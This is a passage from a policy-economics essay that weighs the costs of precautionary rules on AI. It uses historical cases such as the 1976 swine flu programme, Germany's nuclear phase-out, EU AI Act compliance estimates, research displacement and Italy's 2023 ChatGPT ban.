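Two of the four genuine false alarms involved no restrictions. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize because it expected a crop disease to destroy much of the harvest, and in 1976 the US government tried to vaccinate the whole population against swine flu. The other two were a cancer warning on saccharin, an artificial sweetener, and US regulators' reluctance to let companies sterilise food with radiation.

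In January 1976 a new strain of swine flu infected twelve soldiers at a base in New Jersey, one of whom died. The virus resembled the one that killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919, and several theories about flu cycles suggested that a pandemic was due. President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate everyone. No pandemic came, and officials suspended the programme after about 40 million of 200 million Americans had received the vaccine, because Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, was more common among vaccinated people. By mid-December officials had reports of 107 cases, including six deaths.

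The programme cost about $124 million, and the lawsuits that followed cost roughly $100 million more. The much milder flu pandemic of 1968 had cost $3.9 billion and killed about 33,000 Americans. On these figures, the programme was worth its financial cost if the chance of a pandemic like that of 1968 was at least 6%, assuming the vaccine would have prevented all the losses, or at least 12% if it would have prevented half. Hansen and Tickner reasonably doubt that the decision was wrong, given what scientists knew at the time. A precaution that proves unnecessary can still have been reasonable when officials adopted it.

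It would have cost less to make the vaccine and store it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic, as one member of the government's vaccine committee suggested. The committee's minutes record no real discussion of this. Officials feared that distribution would take too long once people fell ill. This was a serious objection, because in the 1957 pandemic, massive outbreaks began before doctors had given more than about a quarter of the doses. But a stockpile would have let officials learn more about the virus before deciding whether to vaccinate, and a British experiment soon indicated that it was not especially contagious. Researchers gave the virus to six volunteers, four of whom developed minor symptoms.

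### Nuclear power and Golden Rice

Nuclear reactors had failed disastrously at Chernobyl in 1986 and at Fukushima in Japan in March 2011, but nobody had shown that a German plant was likely to do the same. Within months of the Fukushima accident, Germany closed eight of its 17 reactors and decided to close the rest by 2022.

Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated the cost of the phase-out from 2011 to 2017, by which time ten reactors had closed. They trained a machine-learning model on hourly data about power plants, demand, weather and fuel prices to predict how much electricity each plant would produce with and without the closures. The closures reduced nuclear output by an estimated 53 terawatt-hours a year. Hard-coal plants made up more than half of the difference, and gas plants and imports made up most of the rest.

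Jarvis and colleagues then used each plant's emissions to estimate that the extra air pollution caused more than 1,100 deaths a year, which they valued at $8.7 billion. Climate damage and higher production costs brought the total to about $12 billion a year. Even the largest estimates of Germany's gains from a lower risk of accidents and less nuclear waste were far smaller.

The death toll is much less certain than the change in coal use. When Jarvis and colleagues instead used readings from air-quality monitors near the plants, the cost of the deaths fell to $4.3 billion, which implies about 540 deaths a year at the same value per life. That method counts only people living within 20 kilometres of a plant, so it probably misses some deaths. The journal version, *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (Jarvis 2022), also gives a lower total, €3 billion to €8 billion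 a year. The main estimate in the 2020 paper assumes that Germany would have built just as much wind and solar power without the closures. But Germany raised its target for renewable electricity in 2020 from 30% to 35% after deciding on the closures. If the closures caused some of the growth in wind and solar, the estimate overstates the extra pollution.

The most important challenge is that the closures may have prevented a severe accident. If such an accident would cost €500 billion, closing the ten German reactors would be worth €3 billion to €8 billion a year only if they would otherwise have had one every 60 to 170 years. The OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition* cites a count of 409 reactors opened worldwide in the 32 years before Chernobyl and 194 in the three decades after it. If these ran for 25 years on average, Chernobyl and Fukushima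 amount to one severe accident in about 750 years for any ten reactors. The German reactors would have had to be roughly four to twelve times as dangerous as that. Two accidents are too few to establish a reliable rate, and somebody who expected far more than €500 billion of damage could still defend the closures, but they would have to justify a specific number.

Germany's nuclear closures would have caused fewer deaths if the country had closed coal plants first, because the damage came from what replaced nuclear power. A government considering a restriction on AI would similarly have to ask what people would use instead.

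Japan also shut down its reactors after Fukushima. Jarvis and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, which found that the shutdown raised electricity prices, so people used less energy and substantially more of them died in very cold weather. Such a study has to separate the effect of prices from that of the campaigns to save electricity that followed the accident. The deaths also depended on a second policy choice, since the government could have subsidised heating for people who couldn't afford it.

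The decline of nuclear power in the United States had causes other than precaution. Hansen and Tickner point out that by late 1975, before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, power companies had already deferred 122 of 191 planned reactors and cancelled nine, mainly because borrowing had become expensive and demand for electricity was growing more slowly. Critics still blame precaution, and the policy scholar John Graham argues that an unofficial moratorium after the accident left the country deeply dependent on fossil fuels. But companies can abandon investments under strict regulation for unrelated reasons, and those investments are not a cost of the regulation.

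Germany's experience also shows that a precaution can look worse as other dangers become clearer. The OECD asks whether, given what is now known about climate change, keeping nuclear power might be the truly precautionary choice.

Critics of precaution also often cite Golden Rice, a genetically modified rice that supplies a precursor of vitamin A. They blame slow approval for blindness and death among children who lack the vitamin. This harm is harder to estimate than the harm from the German closures, because the rice was not yet on sale. An economist has to assume when breeders would have had a variety that farmers wanted to grow, how many families would have eaten it, and how much it would have improved their diets. If breeding problems caused some of the delay, regulators are responsible for only part of the loss. Hansen and Tickner list genetically modified organisms as a whole among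 the undecided cases. Estimating what patients would lose if a regulator delayed an AI model requires similar assumptions, because nobody would have used the model yet.

### Restrictions that governments later relaxed

American restrictions on food irradiation lasted more than a decade, although Hansen and Tickner argue that regulators can quickly correct a needless restriction. Regulators approved irradiated bacon in 1963, but withdrew their approval in 1968 after a review found that animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring. They allowed no further uses until the early 1980s, when the World Health Organization concluded that food treated with low doses was safe. The US Food and Drug Administration then reviewed more than 400 toxicology studies and found only five sound enough to support safety on their own. Consumers stayed suspicious even after the agency reversed its position.

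Biologists moved much faster with recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. In 1974 a group of leading scientists chaired by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments. Nobody had been hurt, but the group feared, for example, that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. At a conference at Asilomar in California in February 1975, scientists agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter safeguards for experiments suspected of being more dangerous, but that the riskiest experiments should still not be done. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines along these lines in June 1976 and began to relax them within a few years.

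The graded safeguards made this possible because they let research continue. Scientists could test whether the feared organisms were dangerous, which a complete halt would have prevented. When the results were reassuring, the NIH could lower the containment level for an experiment without abandoning the whole system. The rules were also conditions on research grants, so officials could revise them without a new law, and scientists who depended on those grants had a strong reason to comply.

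The good safety record that followed is weak evidence about whether the pause was necessary, because the record would look the same whether the safeguards had worked or there had never been any danger. The pause was short and covered only certain experiments, so even if it was a mistake, it did fairly little harm.

The American government also restricted nitrites, which preserve cured meat, only narrowly. Americans debated a ban in the late 1970s because scientists had found that nitrites can form substances in the body that cause cancer. But nitrites also prevent botulism, an often fatal form of food poisoning, and no single substitute did everything they did. The Department of Agriculture kept nitrites legal but ordered producers to use less and to add vitamin C or a similar compound, which blocks the harmful reaction. Its inspectors let plants that failed a test correct their methods.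 Within a year of the start of monitoring, nearly all bacon had no detectable levels of the harmful substances.

### How far does the comparison with AI hold?

AI changes much faster than any of these technologies. The NIH guidelines appeared about two years after Berg's letter. If the length of software tasks that AI models can complete doubles every 4.2 months, as METR's recent measurements suggest, it grows about fiftyfold in that time. A rule written for one generation of models could be obsolete before it took effect. PreventionWeb, summarising the European Environment Agency's 2013 volume, reports a similar concern that technological risks in general may now spread faster than society can recognise and respond to them. But some evidence about AI also arrives quickly. A cyberattack does its damage within days or weeks, whereas asbestos took decades to kill, so regulators may be able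 to correct some mistakes much sooner.

Frontier models also have far more uses than saccharin or nitrites. Hansen and Tickner observe that the false alarms about saccharin and irradiation did limited harm because people had alternatives, such as other sweeteners and better hygiene. A hospital that lost access to an AI model's advanced virology functions might likewise use specialist software or apply for vetted access. But a halt in training would affect thousands of uses at once, many of them without good substitutes. Electricity is a better comparison because it also has many uses, and the nuclear closures had effects unrelated to reactor safety. They harmed the lungs of people living near coal plants and affected the temperature of Japanese homes.

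AI models are harder to control than the reactors Germany closed, because they can be copied. Once a developer has published a model's weights, a regulator cannot recall them. Research can also move elsewhere, as some stem-cell and pathogen research did when governments restricted it. But training a frontier model still takes enormous data centres, which are easier to find than biology laboratories, so the comparison with nuclear power is closest before a model is released. AI regulators also lack the NIH's advantage of funding much of the research it regulated, since private companies build most frontier models with their own money.

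The choice of cases can also mislead. The European Environment Agency mostly collected warnings that proved right, and the critics of precaution collected warnings they believed were wrong, so neither collection shows how often a credible warning turns out to be true. Successful precautions are also easy to forget, and when governments prevent a disaster, people may conclude that there was never any danger, as some American critics did with the ozone layer. No historical list can include a technology that caused human extinction, so the absence of such a case is weak evidence that one is impossible.

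A fairer test would take every credible warning that scientists gave in, say, 1970, choosing the cases before looking at the outcomes, and follow each one for several decades. It would have to record both whether the danger was real and how costly the proposed precautions were. Even then, most of the warnings would probably concern a single chemical or product rather than a technology with thousands of uses.

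## What do AI restrictions cost?

A restriction on AI has at least four kinds of cost, and different people bear them.

| Cost | Who bears it |
|---|---|
| Compliance | Developers first, then customers if prices rise; taxpayers fund the regulator |
| Lost entry and competition | People who would have founded or financed new companies, and customers with less choice |
| Delayed benefits | Users, including patients waiting for a treatment |
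| Lost safety learning | Researchers and security teams without access to a model, and the victims of accidents they could have prevented |

Official estimates mostly cover compliance, which is the easiest to count. For rules on frontier models, it is probably the smallest of the four.

### Compliance

The EU's AI Act imposes most of its paperwork on high-risk systems, such as software that grades students or screens job applicants. In *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, written for the European Commission before the Act passed, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) estimated that these duties would cost €29,277 for a system that cost €170,000 to develop, or about 17% of the development cost. They listed the tasks each duty would create, used the German statistical office's standard tables to estimate how long the tasks would take,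 and checked the results with experts and companies.

The Commission used this study but reached a much lower figure of €6,000 to €7,000 per system, which appears in the European Commission's *Impact assessment / Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for Artificial Intelligence*. It left out two of the five duties:

| Duty | Estimated cost | Did the Commission count it for a typical developer? |
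|---|---|---|
| Quality of training data | €2,763 | Yes |
| Documents and records | €4,390 | Yes |
| Information for users | €3,627 | Yes |
| Human oversight | €7,764 | No, because the system's users pay for it |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 | No, because well-run companies already do this work |

The remaining three duties cost about €10,000. The Commission then deducted a third for work that companies would do anyway. Neither deduction is unreasonable, but somebody still has to pay for human oversight. The Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of such assessments, gave a negative opinion on a draft.

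The estimates for whole economies differ even more. Renda and colleagues expected the Act to cost the AI industry worldwide €1.6 billion to €3.3 billion in 2025, assuming that 10% of systems were high-risk. The Commission expected at most €100 million to €500 million a year, plus about €100 million for checking compliance. Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* gave a far higher figure. The Center for Data Innovation, which published it, is a think tank whose parent organisation accepts donations from technology companies.

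CEPS, the research institute that led the official study, replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021) that Mueller had misused its numbers. He had apparently applied the 17% to all spending on AI, although the main duties cover only high-risk systems. Correcting that alone would reduce his estimate from €31 billion to about €3 billion. Renda and colleagues also expected ordinary good practice and experience to lower the cost by about 36%, to €2 billion over five years.

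Mueller also claimed that a small company could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk system. He seems to have added the study's highest estimate for setting up a quality management system, €330,000, to a year's upkeep of €71,400. The Commission told Tech Monitor that this would be a "truly exceptional case", because most of the affected companies already had such a system, but Mueller stood by his figure. The maximum is a poor guide to the typical cost, but a company without a quality management system would still face a large expense. Even the study's lowest estimate for setting one up, €193,000, exceeds the €174,000 of value that the average small or medium-sized European company adds in a year. Renda and colleagues left the fees of outside lawyers and consultants out of all these estimates.

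In November 2025 the European Commission proposed simplifying the AI Act in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Its *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) estimated the savings at €297 million to €433 million a year. Of that, €223 million, or between half and three-quarters, would come from removing companies' duty to make sure their staff understood AI. Officials calculated the €223 million by multiplying 222,750 companies by €1,000, a rough guess at the saving per company.

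Postponing the high-risk rules until technical standards were ready would save another €68 million to €204 million. Officials asked companies how much more compliance would cost without standards, and calculated an average increase of 34%. Two-fifths of the companies gave no figure, and the average appears to count them as expecting no increase. Leaving them out would raise the average to about 57%. Officials also estimated that about 7,000 more companies could use a simpler quality management system, but did not estimate the savings. Some of these companies could save far more from this than from the other changes.

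These savings have little to do with frontier models, since none of those for businesses comes from lighter duties on developers of general-purpose models. The Commission also had an interest in both sets of figures, because it wanted to show in 2021 that the Act would be cheap and in 2025 that simplifying it would save money. It did no full impact assessment of the 2025 proposal, explaining in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) that the changes were technical and left no meaningful options to compare.

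American estimates of the costs to frontier developers rest on much less evidence. In 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, proposed that developers of the most powerful models report regularly to the government, and estimated that compliance would take 333 hours in the first year. *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US*, from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank that generally favours light regulation, collected estimates from three AI models. Claude estimated 1,140 hours, Grok 380 and ChatGPT 280. AEI concluded that officials systematically underestimate such costs, but chatbots' guesses are weak evidence, and ChatGPT's was lower than the official figure.

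SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier models, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports and to report critical safety incidents, according to the California Legislature's analysis. There seems to be no published official estimate of what developers will spend to comply with it or with New York's similar RAISE Act.

Even a high estimate of what reports and risk assessments cost is small compared with the largest AI developers' budgets. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that the cost of the largest training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 and would pass $1 billion by 2027 if the trend continued. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing an unnamed source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion. If a developer employed 50 people full-time on reports and risk assessments,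 at $500,000 each a year, it would spend $25 million annually. That is 2.5% of the cost of a $1 billion training run and less than four hours of Anthropic's revenue.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses this point to defend a demanding rule requiring developers to present a structured, evidence-based argument that a model is safe. If the rule covers only frontier developers, the few companies affected can afford to comply, and the regulator has fewer cases to review. A broader rule would affect businesses that hardly think of themselves as AI companies. The UK government's *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance* warns of substantial extra costs for the many firms that build AI tools for their own use.

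These figures cover paperwork and assessment. Limits on what a company may train or sell are far more expensive. In Gan's model, for example, safety research uses all of the company's computing power more than half the time.

### Entry and competition

The best evidence on how restrictions keep new products off the market comes from other kinds of regulation. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, governs how organisations of almost any size handle personal data. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. After the GDPR took effect, about a third of the available apps disappeared and the number of new ones fell by half.

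Many of the apps that disappeared may have had few users. But nobody can tell in advance which new apps will succeed, so fewer launches also mean fewer successes. Janssen and colleagues used a model of app supply and demand to estimate that the GDPR would reduce the benefit people get from apps by about a third in the long run. They did not put a value on the extra privacy, so the result does not show that the law was a mistake. The study also mainly compares the periods before and after May 2018, so other changes in the app market at that time could explain some of the fall.

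Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018), in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, compared investment in young European technology companies with investment in American ones before and after the GDPR took effect. Relative to American companies, the weekly number of European deals fell by 17.6% and the average amount raised per deal by 39.6%. If some investors moved their money from Europe to the United States, this method counts it twice, as a loss in Europe and a gain in America, and so overstates the total loss. The study also covers only the first few months, when investors may just have been waiting to see how strictly authorities would enforce the law.

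Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023), in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, studied the many additional labour regulations that French companies face once they have 50 employees. These regulations give a company with 49 employees a reason not to grow. Using administrative records, they found that the share of companies that innovate drops sharply just below the threshold. Companies just below it also responded less to new demand for their products, which would normally encourage them to invent more. Using a model fitted to these data, Aghion and colleagues estimated that the regulations lower innovation in France by about 5.4%, a welfare loss equivalent to 2.2% of consumption.

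The lost innovation consisted of small improvements. A company just below the threshold for new regulations gains little from a minor invention that would make it grow, but a major one can still be worth the added regulation.

The GDPR studies are a poor guide to the effects of rules that bind only a few frontier developers. A start-up that builds a tutoring app on another company's model would have nothing to file under such rules. They would hurt it only if the supplier responded by raising its price, removing useful functions or withholding the model from the country that imposed them. The studies are a better guide to the effects of the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, which can apply to small companies directly.

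The French study is more relevant to frontier rules, since many of them have a threshold too. A developer could train a model just below a compute threshold to avoid the duties above it, and has more reason to do so when those duties are heavy. *SB 53 FAQs*, which defends the bill, reports expert estimates that a training run above the bill's threshold would cost in the high tens of millions of dollars. A company that can afford this is unlikely to settle for a weaker model to save a few hundred hours of reporting, but it might well do so to avoid a year-long licensing procedure.

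A fixed threshold also covers more companies as computation gets cheaper. If the price fell by 30% a year, a training run that costs $80 million today would cost about $13 million in five years, which many more companies could afford. Legislators can raise the threshold, but they often neglect such updates. A 2017 Deloitte survey, cited in Thierer's essay for the Technology Liberation Front, found that 68% of US federal regulations had never been updated.

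Regulation can also protect the companies it burdens. The hypothetical compliance bill of $25 million would be trivial for Anthropic but would take a quarter of the budget of a new rival with $100 million. A rule meant to restrain the largest developers could therefore help them keep competitors out. Legislators can reduce this effect by basing the duties on a company's revenue as well as its models, although a small company's model can be just as dangerous as a large one's.

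Large companies also make the argument about new entrants. Euronews (2024) reported that CCIA Europe, an industry association whose members include several of the biggest technology companies, had warned that premature regulation would "hinder new entrants", based on a study it had commissioned. Many of its members would have to compete with those entrants, so they are probably also concerned about their own costs.

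The Commission argued in 2021 that the AI Act would help small companies in some respects, because a legal guarantee that a product is safe matters more to customers who have never heard of the company selling it. That is plausible for a hospital buying diagnostic software, but nobody has shown that the gain offsets the cost of compliance.

### The cost of a month's delay

The cost of a delay depends mainly on whether people get the benefits later or not at all. Suppose, for illustration, that a new model would be worth $100 million a month to its users for 24 months, and that they discount future benefits by 3% a year.

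If the model has a fixed backlog of work, such as translating an archive, a month's delay moves all 24 months of benefits back by one month. The only loss is from getting the benefits later, which comes to about $6 million. But if a better model will replace this one on a fixed date, the delay leaves users with only 23 months of benefits. They lose a month's benefits, worth $100 million, or about 17 times as much.

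Most delays would probably eliminate some benefits and postpone others. If a quarter of the first month's benefits would go to patients whose treatment cannot wait, and the rest can be postponed, the delay costs about $29 million.

These differences change the break-even probability, 1/(1 + *R*). If the delay would prevent $10 billion of damage from a harmful model, the results are as follows.

| What happens to a month's benefits | Cost of the delay | Break-even probability of harm |
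|---|---|---|
| All postponed | $6 million | 0.06% |
| A quarter lost, the rest postponed | $29 million | 0.3% |
| All lost | $100 million | 1% |

A rule that also makes every later model a month late costs more than a single delay, because users lose a month of each new improvement. If a model would raise the monthly benefit from $100 million to $200 million, releasing it a month late would cost users another $100 million, and the loss would recur with each generation.

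Such losses are easy to overlook, but companies have an incentive to exaggerate the benefits of a model they want to sell. A regulator should ask which benefits depend on this model, because many users could do nearly as well for a month with the previous one. In the example, if the previous model provided benefits worth $80 million a month, the loss would fall from $100 million to $20 million.

A faster release does not always lead to faster adoption, because accidents and public distrust can also keep people from using a technology. Suppose a model provides benefits worth $100 million a month, and releasing it without a month of tests carries a 5% chance of an accident that would make customers avoid it for six months. If the tests would prevent this, they would avoid an expected loss of $30 million, not counting the accident's direct harm. That would justify testing if the delay only postponed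 the model's benefits, but would not be enough on its own if a month's benefits were lost completely.

A 2002 report by a British interdepartmental group, cited by the OECD, argued that precaution can encourage innovation by giving people confidence that somebody is controlling the risks. The UK government's analysis likewise found that greater consumer trust could offset much of the cost of AI regulation, but called the finding indicative because there was little information about trust. A restriction can also reduce trust by suggesting that a product is dangerous, which may partly explain Americans' lasting suspicion of irradiated food.

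### Lost safety learning

Restrictions can also stop people from learning how to make AI safer. To protect privacy, the GDPR generally forbids companies to process sensitive personal data, such as information about ethnicity or health. But a developer may need this data to find out whether its system treats some groups unfairly. The AI Act lets developers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias, and the European Commission proposed extending this permission to all AI systems and models.

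Research exemptions help only if researchers know what they cover. The AI Act has such exemptions, but companies and other organisations consulted by the European Commission asked for guidance on how the exemptions apply in practice, including in early research on medicines. A cautious university or company may abandon a permitted project because its lawyers can't tell whether it is exempt, and no estimate of compliance costs would include that loss.

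Computer security presents a harder problem because defenders and attackers want the same abilities. Suppose a regulator lets only 50 approved organisations use a model that excels at finding software flaws. A hospital outside this group cannot use the model to check its own systems. If attackers have nothing nearly as good, the restriction protects the hospital while the approved organisations fix the software it uses. But if attackers can get a model almost as good elsewhere, the restriction mostly weakens the hospital's defences. The regulator therefore has to know how far the restricted model is ahead of the best one available to attackers, and to check again whenever somebody releases a new model.

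Howell (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, shares Thierer's doubts about advance rules. She argues that some harm is inevitable while society learns how people will use AI systems, and she would rely more on insurance and redress for victims. This makes sense for a faulty tutoring app, whose users can claim compensation, but no insurer could compensate the victims of an epidemic that killed millions.

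Learning more about safety can greatly improve a regulator's decisions. In the earlier signal-detection example, a better test cut their expected cost by nearly half. If a restriction keeps researchers from improving the test, that saving is lost for as long as the regulator uses the weaker one. This loss, unlike a delay in releasing a product, is easy to avoid when researchers can study the model under secure conditions before its public release.

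## Do strict rules push AI research into less transparent places?

When a regulator restricts dangerous work, the work may move to another country, another firm or a less visible setting, which is called displacement. In the earlier pathogen example, a company facing a six-month delay could move its research to a country without such a rule, or its customers could switch to a less careful firm. The company could also obey the order but keep using the model inside its own offices, where no outsider can examine it.

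*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) calls displacement a "predictable failure mode" of rules that target particular applications or technical features. Harm seems to fall in the areas regulators watch but rises elsewhere, sometimes among people who are harder to hold accountable. If the increase outweighs the reduction, a strict rule makes AI more dangerous overall.

### When would displacement make a rule backfire?

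The argument is that a strict rule makes some work more expensive, the work moves to avoid the expense, the new setting is less open or less safe, and total risk therefore rises. The conclusion doesn't automatically follow, because the rule also reduces the risk from the work that stays.

Whether a strict rule raises total risk depends on how much work moves and how much more dangerous it becomes. As an illustration, suppose a share *s* of the restricted work moves and becomes *k* times as risky, while the rule removes all the risk from the rest. The remaining risk is *sk* times the original, so total risk rises only if *sk* exceeds 1. If 30% of the work moves and becomes twice as dangerous, total risk still falls by 40%. With the same share moving, total risk rises only if that work becomes more than about 3.3 times as dangerous.

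Few rules remove all the risk from the work that stays. If a rule removes only a fraction *e* of that risk, total risk becomes (1 − *s*)(1 − *e*) + *sk*, which is higher than before the rule when *k* exceeds 1 + *e*(1 − *s*)/*s*. The table shows how many times as dangerous the displaced work must become before total risk rises.

| Share of the work that moves | The rule removes all the risk from the rest | The rule removes half the risk from the rest |
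|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 5.5 |
| 30% | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.5 |
| 80% | 1.25 | 1.1 |

If 30% of AI research moves to less transparent places and becomes twice as dangerous, a rule that halves the risk of the rest lowers total risk by only 5%. Rules are therefore most likely to backfire when they are expensive to obey but do little for safety.

The value of *k* also depends on which danger is being considered. If a company keeps a model in-house, outsiders can't use it to make a pathogen, so the risk of misuse falls. But the risk that the company loses control of the model might rise, because employees often use versions with fewer safeguards.

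### Factories, stem cells and pathogens

Economists have long tested the pollution-haven hypothesis, which holds that strict environmental rules drive dirty industries to countries with lax ones. *The impacts of environmental regulations on competitiveness*, a 2017 review by Dechezleprêtre and Sato, found that such rules can harm trade, employment and productivity in the short run and influence where companies put their plants, especially in industries that pollute heavily or use a lot of energy. But the effects were small compared with general trends in production. According to the OECD's *Global value chains, environmental policies, and the Pollution Haven hypothesis*, a wider gap in strictness between two countries doesn't change how much they trade overall, but the stricter country becomes somewhat less competitive in dirty industries and somewhat more competitive in cleaner ones.

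A common explanation is that pollution control is a small part of most companies' costs. Levinson and Taylor, in *Unmasking the pollution haven effect*, accept that the effect may be small but doubt that it is zero. They also note that some earlier studies gave strange results, such as larger effects in cleaner industries, which suggests a problem with the studies.

Reports and risk assessments are likewise a small part of a frontier developer's budget, so the comparison with factories suggests that requiring them would push little research elsewhere. The comparison is a poor guide to the effects of a ban or a long delay, which would cost a developer far more than a filter costs a factory.

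Stem-cell research is a closer comparison, because scientists can move more easily than factories. In August 2001 the American government stopped funding research on human embryonic stem cells extracted after that date. The objection was moral, and scientists could still do the work with other money. *Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) counted later papers that cited the field's founding articles, and compared them with papers in another new area of genetics that the policy did not affect. American output was 35–40% lower than expected. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003, and output then recovered. Scientists at elite universities and those with foreign partners accounted for much of the recovery.

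Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, examined 1,847 papers published up to 2010 and found that the restriction had no significant effect on the country's total output. American scientists contributed to 34% of the papers, the same share as in the comparison field. But the research became concentrated in states that paid for it themselves, above all California. American stem-cell scientists also turned to colleagues in countries with flexible rules, working with them 3.9 times as often as with colleagues in strict countries. In fields without the restriction, the ratio was 1.5.

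Countries with stricter policies, such as Germany and Japan, fell further behind in embryonic stem-cell research. Together they produced 28% of other stem-cell research in this period but only 11% of the research on embryonic cells. A legal ban therefore seems to suppress local work more than a limit on government funding does, although cultural attitudes also differed between these countries.

This evidence supports the claim that restricted research moves, but not that it becomes more dangerous. Much of the American collaboration was with scientists in Canada, Britain and Israel, and nothing in either study suggests that their laboratories were less safe or more secretive. Supporters of the displacement argument for AI have to show separately that research would move to places that are less safe or more secretive.

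*Pathogen Security* describes an analysis by Dias and colleagues of American laws that tightened security around research on dangerous pathogens after the attacks of September 2001. Before 2002, each million dollars of funding produced about 17 papers on anthrax bacteria and 14 on Ebola; afterwards the figures were 3 and 6. Papers on an unregulated microbe also fell, from 26 to 17 per million dollars, so the laws can explain only part of the decline. Yet the total number of anthrax and Ebola papers rose markedly, because the government was spending much more. The rules probably made the work more expensive without driving it away. AI developers might also tolerate expensive rules where investment is growing quickly.

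In October 2014, after several safety lapses, the US government paused funding for some experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* explains that the pause covered every government agency, although only the health department had funded the projects under review. Researchers therefore couldn't take a rejected project to another agency. Agency heads could allow an experiment only if it was "urgently necessary" for public health or national security. The pause lasted until December 2017, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. Nobody appears to have measured how much of this work moved abroad, so the pause is weak evidence for either side.

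A newer American policy explicitly addresses displacement. It ends federal support for what it calls dangerous gain-of-function research, which alters microbes in ways that can make them more harmful. Infection Control Today (2026) quotes its statement that some research "should not be undertaken domestically or abroad in any circumstance". CIDRAP News' *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that officials will also check whether foreign institutions seeking American money for other research meet American biosafety standards. This makes it harder to move a project abroad and keep the grant. The policy does not cover laboratories funded by private or foreign money, although officials plan to consider privately funded research next. A similar policy for AI would therefore miss most frontier work.

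### What users did when Italy banned ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, because it saw no legal basis for the way the company collected personal data. Software developers in neighbouring countries could still use ChatGPT, so economists were able to compare them with Italian ones.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, followed more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Among Italians who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing a new software release fell by about half in the first two working days after Italy banned ChatGPT, then recovered. The three other measures of output did not change significantly.

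They also found signs that people were getting around the ban. On the first working day, Italian searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can hide a user's country, rose by 52 points on a scale of 0 to 100. Over the week, the number of people using hard-to-block connections to Tor, a network that conceals where its users are, rose by about 9%. Use of ordinary Tor connections hardly changed. People who search for a VPN may not use one, so these figures don't measure how many people reached ChatGPT.

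*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) replaced this study a year later with a larger one. It compared more than 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain over the four working days before and after the ban, and found no significant effect on overall output. Less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two days, perhaps because they had stopped relying on faulty answers. More experienced programmers did slightly less routine work, such as resolving reported problems. The sharp fall in the 2023 paper is therefore weak evidence that the ban did great economic damage.

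Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, suspected that a few days was too short to measure changes in software development. They studied 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the ban until four weeks after it ended. They found that losing ChatGPT reduced productivity by 6.4% and the use of new programming languages by 8.4%. They also tested whether VPNs, which many employers forbid on work computers, or rival chatbots could have distorted these figures, and concluded that any effect was small. The two teams disagree about productivity, but neither found that users had escaped the ban completely.

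Circumvention hardly made the danger worse in this case. Someone using ChatGPT through a VPN had the same product with much the same privacy problems, so *k* was close to 1. The ban reduced the number of Italians whose data OpenAI could collect, unless everybody got around it. It also gave OpenAI a reason to respond to the authority's concerns, and the authority allowed the service back within the month.

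Banning a dangerous model could have worse effects if users switched to an unmonitored one. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) predicts that severe limits on access will lead to "shadow AI", or use through informal channels, and send customers to providers outside Western regulation. It argues that governments can keep more of this activity visible to auditors by offering an alternative, such as subsidised access to models on a monitored cloud service. Some people would still leave to avoid oversight, and they may be the most dangerous users, so a small *s* could come with a large *k*. In the pathogen example, vetted access for universities would keep most biologists within the system, but it would not attract someone planning an attack.

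### Would developers leave?

A company can escape a country's rules either by moving its staff and computers elsewhere or by no longer selling there. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026) describes "regulatory flight", in which organisations choose not to develop AI in places with stricter rules. The cause may be a prohibition, the burden of complying, or uncertainty about what a new law means.

A developer can withhold a new model from Europe without moving its research. Europeans lose the model's benefits, but the company can still train it and sell it elsewhere. Withholding the model protects Europeans from local harms, such as a biased hiring system, but gives them little protection from an epidemic that somebody starts on another continent with the model's help.

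Companies also threaten to leave more readily than they actually do. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites a May 2023 Reuters report that OpenAI's chief executive said the company might quit the EU if its rules were too burdensome. A month earlier, when it faced an actual ban in Italy, OpenAI had addressed the regulator's concerns and returned. Italy is a single case, but it is better evidence than the threat, because a company loses nothing by threatening to leave.

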